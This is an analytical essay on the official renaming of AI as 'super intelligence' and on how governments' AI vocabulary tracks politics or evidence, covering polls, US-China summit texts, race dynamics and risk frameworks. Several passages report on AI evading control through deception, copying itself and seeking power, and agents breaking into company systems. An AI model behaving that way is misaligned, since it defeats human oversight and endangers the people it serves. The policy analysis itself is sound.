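| What the word covers | AI beyond human cognition, or able to destroy humanity | Everything the law calls artificial intelligence |
| Harms given as a reason | Disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic | None |
| What the government should do | Ban it | Use the new name |

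Sanders and Casar make a threat claim that fits the theory of securitisation well. They say that humanity's survival is at stake and ask for a measure that the United States hardly ever applies to a commercial technology. Their claim isn't a threat assessment, however. Sanders named kinds of catastrophe to reporters, but Roll Call's account of the bill and his remarks includes no estimate of how likely any of them is.

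They also had political reasons for it. They presented the bill six weeks before an election in which most voters preferred candidates who wanted guardrails. Republicans controlled Congress, so the bill had little chance of becoming law soon. Casar was also urging fellow Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires, and Common Dreams quotes him predicting that such money would become "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group. Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, attacked the renaming itself. According to NOWnews, he complained that the administration had responded to the risks by changing the name and letting the companies police themselves.

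Sanders and Casar took some risk, because well-funded AI super PACs could spend against them. They also went further than some allies wanted. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A politician who only wanted to be popular could have asked for independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans supported, and left out the ban.

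The renaming could make it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. If "super intelligence" comes to mean chatbots and film recommendations, a ban will sound absurd to anyone who uses them. There is little reason to think Trump planned this effect, since "super" wasn't among the names he first proposed.

### Can a new name change people's minds?

In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues described automated decision-making systems with different terms, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". They reported in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022) that the choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. They pointed out that someone could therefore choose terms strategically.

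An older experiment suggests how much a political label can affect people's answers. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether they thought "global warming" or "climate change" was really happening, varying the phrase at random. Among Republicans, 44% said global warming was real and 60% said climate change was. Democrats answered almost the same way to both, at about 87% and 86%.

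Trump claimed at the United Nations that campaigners had switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because the planet was cooling, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*. The planet has been warming, but the remark suggests he thinks people change a name when the old one has become a liability.

A 16-point difference would matter a great deal in an argument about AI. But the two climate phrases make slightly different claims, and a person who has just had a cold winter can doubt the warming without doubting the change. People may also picture a different machine when asked about "super intelligence" than when asked about "artificial intelligence", so a change in their answers might not mean they had changed their minds about the chatbot they already use. Quinnipiac's question about the parties used the old term, so it can't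 settle this. A better test would show two random halves of a sample the same product and change only its name.

Tests of policies and arguments show what besides a name can influence voters. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), from an advocacy group, describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It found that 57% wanted to keep out a proposed data centre with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when safety rules were attached. The Rainey Center read voters arguments for data centres and found that lower taxes and new jobs impressed them more than competition with China. In a related test, 42% said the prospect of a better electricity grid made them more supportive. People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, so figures like this are probably too high, but the results suggest that voters care about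 what they would get.

Few Americans seem to have taken up the new name. Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, examined a month of Google searches in late November and found that people in all fifty states searched for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence". Searches are better evidence of habit than of opinion, since people can approve of a name without searching for it. Enten also cited the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, which put approval of Trump's handling of AI at 30%. Quinnipiac's figure in September was 5 points lower, but one poll surveyed adults and the other registered voters, so the difference doesn't show that he had become more popular.

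### Why reassure people with an alarming word?

Enten thinks "superintelligence" is about the worst word a politician could choose to calm the public about AI. He cites a September CNN/SSRS poll in which 88% of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans, and the new name suggests that it already has. The Daily Beast reports that he concluded the label could make things worse for Trump.

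This could even support the view that the word reports a danger. If Trump wanted to calm voters, knew that "super intelligence" would frighten them and used it anyway, Crawford and Sobel's model implies that people should take the word more seriously.

But he doesn't seem to have known. He said that the name "sounds much better", and his other candidates were "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". To someone who hasn't read Bostrom, "super" is a word of praise. A speaker who expects approval isn't making a sacrifice, even if the word turns out to frighten the audience, so the model gives no reason to treat his choice as a confession.

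The president may also have cared less about the 88% than about his supporters and the companies. Republicans were split 51% to 47% over whether AI was good for society in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, and his enthusiasm might have moved some of them. Other voters may have heard a threat in the same word. He may also have had no audience in mind and simply liked the sound of it, which his remark in late 2025 makes plausible. However, he put the name to a public vote three times in three days and dropped the option that offended people, which suggests he was considering how others would react.

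## What is the case that the word is aimed at foreign governments?

Trump told the UN General Assembly that he hoped documents around the world would use the new name, and he raised it with Xi Jinping later the same week. American officials then used it in their account of the summit. A president who cared only about voters at home would have less reason to do these things, although voters also follow summits.

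A government could want foreigners to draw several conclusions from such a word:

| Conclusion | Main audience | What Washington would gain |
|---|---|---|
| America leads in AI | Everyone | Prestige and a stronger hand in negotiations |
| Rivals can't catch up | China | A rival that spends less or settles on American terms |
| American AI is the kind to buy | Allies and developing countries | Sales, and influence over technical standards |
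| America will accept no international limits | Members of the United Nations | Fewer proposals for treaties |

Officials could want all of this without thinking that AI is dangerous. The aims also conflict. An ally that believes nobody can catch America may buy its AI, or may worry about depending on a supplier that could cut it off. China might respond to a boast by spending more. A country far ahead can slow down a little without losing its lead, which weakens the usual argument for racing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump claimed a lead of at least a year while refusing to slow down.

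### Kratsios at the Security Council

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave the fullest official statement to foreign governments using the new name in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) quotes him warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He told the other governments to make laws for their own people, as Congress would for Americans. He called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence" and said it had acted to keep the frontier moving safely, so there was no reason to pause.

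According to MeriTalk, he said the government had worked with companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses. He also promised "permissionless innovation", which usually means that companies can release products without asking the government first.

"Leader in frontier superintelligence" is a startling phrase to anyone who knows the research term, because nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence. Most of those present would have known that Trump had renamed AI the day before, and Anews explained the word to its readers as his new name for AI. A diplomat could still, in theory, have heard the announcement of a secret breakthrough, because the research term and the official name sound the same and Trump had not yet signed the order defining the name.

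Kratsios had been giving foreign governments much the same message for a year, using the old word. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes his 2025 rejection of global governance. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes what he told the Security Council that year. His positions line up closely:

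| Subject | 2025, under "AI" | 2026, under "superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| International rules | Rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI" | Rejects a "globalist scheme of control" |
| American leadership | American AI as "the global gold standard" | America as "the leader in frontier superintelligence" |
| Other countries | "Sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure | "Sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity" |
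| Fear of AI | Existential risk is an "ideological fixation" | Free people "refuse to be ruled by fear" |

Other officials said similar things between the two speeches. In February, Kratsios (2026) reminded his hosts in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vice President J. D. Vance had tried to move the debate "from safety to opportunity". In June, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, opposed frameworks written by international bodies but saw benefits in working with other countries on some national security threats.

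A foreign ministry that had followed these speeches learned something about American policy from the list of safety measures, which included steps the government had taken only that summer. It learned nothing about policy from the new word, since Kratsios could have read out the same list under the old name.

The warnings at that Security Council meeting came from people who said "AI". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and of models that their developers can no longer control. He asked for common global standards for testing models against both dangers. The American official said "superintelligence" but argued that the world needed no such standards, so a listener who took the word as a sign of alarm would have misread the official's position.

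### Two accounts of one summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results on the Friday evening, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency, prints the Chinese list in full. The State Council, China's cabinet, used the same wording in its English text, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) by the staff of ChinaTechNews shows. On AI, the two governments wrote:

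| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
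| The term itself | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The passages are so alike that the two sides probably agreed on the wording but left each other free to choose the noun. The two accounts differ more on other subjects. The Americans wrote that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while the Chinese wrote that Iran should honour its existing commitment not to develop one. The White House also reported that Trump had argued for arms control talks with Russia and China, which the Chinese list leaves out. Each government evidently described the summit to suit itself.

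The last row of the table shows a real disagreement between the US and China. According to The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026), the White House said the two countries had agreed to use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", a phrase that doesn't specify which technologies. But Chinese officials wrote "AI" wherever the Americans wrote "SI", which they would have had no reason to do if Xi had agreed to the term in any ordinary sense.

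Trump described the conversation more loosely. In a post quoted by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, he wrote that Xi, "like almost everyone else", had "seemed to like" the new name. Xi could have given that impression just by being polite to his host. China's foreign ministry did not confirm or deny the story. It said that China "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", and that since the technology keeps developing, all parties could discuss the question and "seek consensus". This statement, made on Saturday, implies that the two leaders had not reached consensus by Friday.

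Trump's post also gives some reason to doubt that he was aiming the word at Beijing. He wrote the post in English for his followers on Truth Social, and he used Xi's supposed approval to persuade them that the name was good.

### What Beijing gains by leaving the question open

China had little to gain from arguing over the name. The summit had produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the two governments were extending a truce in their trade dispute. Trump plainly cared about the name. Chinese officials avoided offending him by respecting "the US side's wording", and they gave up nothing they might want later.

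A Chinese official who said "SI" would be using a label that Trump had attached to an American achievement. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that "Americans invented SI" and that the United States was proud to be the world leader in it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi, by contrast, has been presenting AI to developing countries as a shared project. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, which includes India, Brazil and Russia. These proposals are easier to promote under the ordinary name, "artificial intelligence", which China's own policy documents also use.

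Sticking to the term "AI" also lets Chinese officials avoid endorsing a claim about the technology. To someone who knows the research meaning of "superintelligence", a government that uses the word for today's systems seems to admit either that machines have overtaken people or that it is badly behind the country that built them.

The two names have the same scope for now, but the difference could still cause trouble in the incident channel. If Trump later restricted "Super Intelligence" to the most capable systems, a failure in a simpler program could count as an "AI incident" in Beijing but not as an "SI incident" in Washington. For example, if a Chinese company's trading software malfunctioned and disrupted an American stock exchange, Chinese officials might expect a call under the agreement while the Americans treated it as an ordinary computer fault.

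Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed institute in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. That would help more than a shared name for the technology. The officials who run the channel need to know which events to report, and neither "SI incident" nor "AI incident" specifies them.

### The talks and the November round

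The two governments had planned to talk about AI before anyone proposed to rename it. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May that they would hold a formal dialogue, and that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Their negotiators had held talks by 21 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) still called the subject AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says that officials meeting in New York before the summit discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats. Trump first asked his followers for a new name on 19 September, so the name can't have led China to agree to the talks.

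Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports what he wanted from the dialogue, which he called a dialogue on SI:

- Protection against risks that both countries face.
- A way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".
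- An exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release.
- An exchange of good practice in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".
- A direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

This list is better evidence of what worries American officials than the name is. A government needs a channel for serious incidents only if it thinks they may happen. But Bessent gave few details, and a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

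Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting between the leaders and reports that a new trade board held its first session by video on 13 November, but it mentions no equivalent for AI. The leaders' conversation may have been the November exchange that both sides had promised, though officials could also have met privately.

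The two governments still used different names for AI afterwards. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that Trump and Xi had agreed on this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also cites Bessent as the source for the agreement. Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent therefore described a specific military commitment, and Xinhua a more general wish. This difference matters far more than the choice between "SI" and "AI" to anyone who wants to know whether a machine could start a war.

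In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an agreement of this kind didn't depend on the new name either.

### Is there a race to superintelligence?

American officials were talking about an AI race with China long before Trump renamed the technology. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission used the term "AGI" but described systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Critics objected that the commission had shown little evidence of a similar programme in China.

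Jay Clayton argues for racing because AI would be more dangerous if a hostile government got it first. Chinese companies are competing hard to build capable models, and some American experts think they are not far behind. This is good evidence of a commercial and military contest over AI, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build a machine far beyond human ability. Calling both a race to superintelligence hides this difference.

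Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing. Developers who think a rival is about to win have a reason to skimp on safety, and officials who regard foreign researchers as opponents will find it harder to cooperate with them. If governments do start to race, they become more likely to fight, and the winner may gain dangerous power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that leaders describe AI as a shared project instead.

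Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued against the Manhattan Project idea in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), saying that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If the machine would give its owner decisive military power, a rival has reason to attack before it is finished. Its makers may also fail to control something that powerful. They concluded that each country would rather hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so agreements and ways of verifying them could work.

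Critics of Trump's policy have made related points. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that by treating America's lead as a matter of national security, the administration can present any proposal to slow down as a strategic danger. Nonzero objects that national sovereignty does not protect a country from a pandemic started abroad with an AI-designed germ. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios, said that the race "is not a law of nature" and results from choices, especially those of the companies.

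These arguments are stronger against a race to build a machine that nobody could control than against ordinary competition over useful software, where finishing second does little harm and neither side has a reason to attack. Since the official name covers both, "winning the super intelligence race" could mean selling more chatbots or building the last invention people ever need to make.

### How a boast can start an arms build-up

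A leader who says his country is far ahead may only want applause, but a foreign government has to consider that he may mean it and may use the lead. If it builds up its own forces or data centres to be safe, the first country feels threatened in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when both governments only want to defend themselves.

An invented example shows when a mere word could set it off. Suppose Beijing values the possible outcomes of an AI race on a scale from 0 to 10:

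| | Washington holds back | Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Beijing races | 8 | 5 |

If Washington holds back, Beijing prefers to hold back too, which gets it 10 rather than 8. If Washington races, Beijing prefers to race, which gets it 5 rather than 0. But Beijing has to guess which Washington is doing. If *p* is the chance that Washington is racing, Beijing gets 10(1 − *p*) on average by holding back and 8(1 − *p*) + 5*p* by racing. The two averages are equal when *p* is 2/7, or about 29%, and Beijing races if *p* is higher.

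Now suppose an American president starts saying "superintelligence", and Beijing thinks that 80% of governments that were racing would use such a word, against 60% of those that weren't. What the word does then depends on where Beijing started:

| Beijing's estimate before the word | Estimate after it | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | Still holds back |
| 25% | 31% | Switches to racing |
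| 60% | 67% | Was already racing |

So a boast is most dangerous when a rival is undecided. In 2026 Beijing had little reason to be undecided, because the White House had called AI a race for global dominance more than a year earlier. The word "superintelligence" could hardly have made Chinese officials much surer that they were in a race.

A boast may discourage a rival from competing, but it may also provoke sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state which feared a rival's bid for superintelligence would try to sabotage it, through cyberattacks or in the worst case by bombing data centres. They expected this threat to deter any such bid, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack, and they warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke such sabotage. If they are right, the president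 would do better to keep quiet if superintelligence were within reach. His talk of it at summits suggests that it isn't, or that he hasn't considered how Beijing might react.

### Did any foreign government change its estimate?

To show that the word worked as a signal, a historian would want a budget, intelligence estimate or diplomatic cable in which a foreign government revised its view of American AI and cited the new name as a reason. No such document is public, but governments keep these papers secret for decades, so their absence after two months means little. Foreign officials' public statements and actions are slightly better evidence, and they show no sign that the word influenced anyone.

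China's public position was much the same in November as in the summer. Xi asked for cooperation and human control, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. BigGo is a weak source for what two presidents said in private. If its account is right, Xi still had no way of knowing whether Trump meant a machine beyond human ability or existing AI software.

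There is no public sign that an ally has bought American AI or dropped a proposal for international rules because of the name "superintelligence." American officials were already promoting exports and refusing global rules under the old name, so it would be hard to credit any success they have now to the new name.

Trump's own remarks abroad became a little more cautious. He had mostly ridiculed worries about AI at the United Nations, but two months later in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" which people must manage carefully. The admission deserves some weight because he wants no limits on AI. But he did not say what the bad elements were, and in the same speech he again rejected any "globalist regulation".

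Beijing reacted more strongly to a trade restriction than to the new name. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Seven weeks earlier, the foreign ministry had responded to the new name by saying it respected "the US side's wording". Chinese officials had good reason to take the chip rules more seriously, because American companies lose customers when they can't sell computing power to China, and Washington would hardly accept that loss for a technology it thought unimportant. But the rules are equally consistent with wanting to stay ahead and with fearing what AI could do.

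## Have changes in official vocabulary followed new evidence or new governments?

If governments choose their words for AI to report danger, the words should change when the evidence does, but if they choose them to express a political position, the words should change when new leaders take office, whatever the evidence. The United States, Britain, the European Union and China offer a rough test. All four changed how they wrote about AI's risks between 2021 and 2025 while watching much the same technology, but only the United States and Britain changed governments.

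### American wording from Biden to Trump

President Biden signed his main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. He began it by writing that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The perils he listed included fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security.

Biden also created a category for the models that worried his officials most, the "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples of what such a model might do:

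- Make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Evade human control through deception.

A company could not take its model out of the category by adding safeguards. Biden's order made specific claims about threats, but it was not a threat assessment because it gave no likelihoods.

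Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. He signed a replacement on 23 January (University of Arizona, *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump's reasons were that Biden's policies held back innovation and that AI should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He left out the dangers Biden had listed, without denying them or citing any test or study showing that they were smaller than people had thought.

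Both presidents defined AI by citing the same provision of American law, and Trump cited it again when he renamed the technology in September 2026. The three orders therefore cover the same technology, though the first describes it as a source of promise and peril, the second describes it as a means to dominance, and the third calls it Super Intelligence.

Vice President JD Vance adopted the new tone at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

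Vance said that the companies most eager for safety rules were often the ones already ahead, and that governments should ask whether such rules would protect the public or those companies. On this view, using the word "safety" already meant taking a position, and dropping it made official language more honest. But a company can profit from a true warning, and Vance offered a motive for exaggerating the danger without giving evidence of how large it was.

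Vance did describe some threats. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that his administration would stop them. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, also quotes him denying that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Biden's government set up the US AI Safety Institute to study the risks of AI. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, and in the next sentence that AI systems would "remain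 secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory.

The office's tasks changed less than its name. Lutnick told it to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety. Writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the office's "core mission under a new name".

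CAISI's duties included looking for hidden flaws in rivals' AI systems and helping to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties gave it a reason to find foreign models more dangerous than American ones.

### Britain's two names for one institute

Britain's Conservative government convened the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the aim was to find "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration there, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either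 deliberate or unintentional".

The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also mentioned problems of control, and said they were worried partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. The word "potential" is compatible with almost any probability, which may be why so many governments could agree to it.

Labour won the July 2024 election and inherited the AI Safety Institute, which the Conservatives had launched at the time of the summit. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on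 bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work "won't change".

Ten days later he told Parliament that the name "better reflects" what the team had always concentrated on. This is only partly right, because when the Conservative government launched the institute, it said the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* therefore called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described it as a turn towards defence and national security, and warned that military and intelligence use of AI models carries its own risks.

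Kyle did cite evidence, but it doesn't explain the new name. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. That warning gave him more reason to keep "safety", which also covers accidents and malfunctions, than to switch to "security", which usually suggests protection from enemies and criminals.

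Politics explains the timing better, though it isn't clear whose politics. Labour wanted economic growth from AI. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeats an observation by the news site TechCrunch that a British growth plan of January 2025, which relied heavily on AI, never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". But British ministers may have wanted to please Washington. When the institute was renamed, Labour had been in office for seven months and Trump for less than four weeks. Kyle announced the name three days after Vance's speech, and the two subjects he excluded, bias and free speech, were ones Vance had complained about. No public document shows that ministers were trying to please Washington, and Kyle could have settled on the name before Vance spoke.

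Setting the official statements side by side shows which dangers survived the two renamings:

| Danger | US, October 2023 | US, June 2025 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Biological risks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| AI that escapes control | Named | Not named | Named | Risks from "the models themselves" |
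| Bias | Named | Not named | Named | Outside the institute's work |

The new governments in both countries continued to list cyberattacks and biological threats as AI risks. Both dropped bias, which had become a partisan issue in America, but they differed on loss of control. Lutnick left it off his list of risks for CAISI to study. He introduced the list with "such as", so CAISI could still study loss of control, but he apparently didn't consider it important enough to name.

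### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union changed its vocabulary while the same person led its executive. In April 2021 the European Commission, under Ursula von der Leyen, proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems mainly by their use, so that a program for screening job applicants, for example, would be "high-risk". The proposal had no category for a general model that people could use for almost anything. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still debating the text, and the final Act of 2024 includes a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

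Economists use "systemic risk" for the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The AI Act uses the term for a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the models.

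The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train it. Engineers estimate that number by multiplying the model's parameters by the pieces of text in its training data, and the result by six. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion pieces of text:

| Parameters | Operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
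| 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A company whose model exceeds the threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that seems equally capable. The developer has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

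The number of operations is a crude guide to danger because it measures how much computation went into training a model. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. The threshold was also a political compromise, as France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect European developers. Still, legislators added the category after a new kind of product had appeared, and a company can dispute the label because it has consequences.

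### Loss of control in Chinese policy

TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. According to its introduction, the framework is meant to build agreement among governments, companies and researchers on how to prevent AI risks. The second version is dated 15 September 2025 in SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

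The second version is blunt about loss of control. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes a passage on sudden leaps in intelligence. It describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". This is close to what Western campaigners fear from superintelligence, but the passage doesn't use the word. The Chinese term, *chaoji zhineng*, doesn't seem to have become standard in Chinese government policy. Chinese officials also kept to "AI" at the September 2026 summit.

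The drafters wrote only that such an outcome "cannot be excluded", without indicating whether they thought it a remote or a serious possibility. Chinese writing also lacked an established definition of AI "loss of control", according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing.

The fear was not new either, since the first version already mentioned, as an extreme scenario, AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). The second version added a principle on preventing loss of control and some practical measures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) mentions circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a requirement that people keep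 the final decision at critical stages. The second version also introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it.

Their stated reason was that the technology had changed. Jiang reports that the preface calls the past year's advances "beyond expectation" and mentions models that reason at length and small, powerful models that anyone can download. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) also refers to a year of rapid development and growing risks. Xi Jinping led China when both versions came out, so a new government can't explain the difference.

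Sheehan and Singer considered whether the second version might have been written for foreigners, and concluded that it was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. Chinese officials had published both versions in English as well as Chinese, and linked them to China's diplomatic initiative on AI. But the government released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week, and presented a different initiative at the United Nations the following week. Ten days after the release, the standards committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

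That makes the wording stronger evidence of real concern, but still only moderate evidence. The framework isn't binding. According to Sheehan and Singer, control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and the government still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and actions.

### The same evidence without an election

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is written by scientists who don't have to please voters, although governments nominate some of the experts who advise them. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, six days after Trump wrote of "dominance". The second, with contributions from more than 100 experts, appeared in February 2026. Both editions call the technology "general-purpose AI", a phrase that neither praises nor condemns it.

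The 2026 edition expresses more concern than Vance did but makes more cautious claims than the campaigners. It concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control but are improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. It also says that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help a novice develop biological weapons. Readers can check that kind of statement against what the companies published.

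Bengio's group wrote the second edition before AI agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, so parts of it were soon out of date. It is most useful here as a record of what governments could have known when they changed their wording in 2025. Nothing in either edition suggests that the risks had shrunk since Bletchley.

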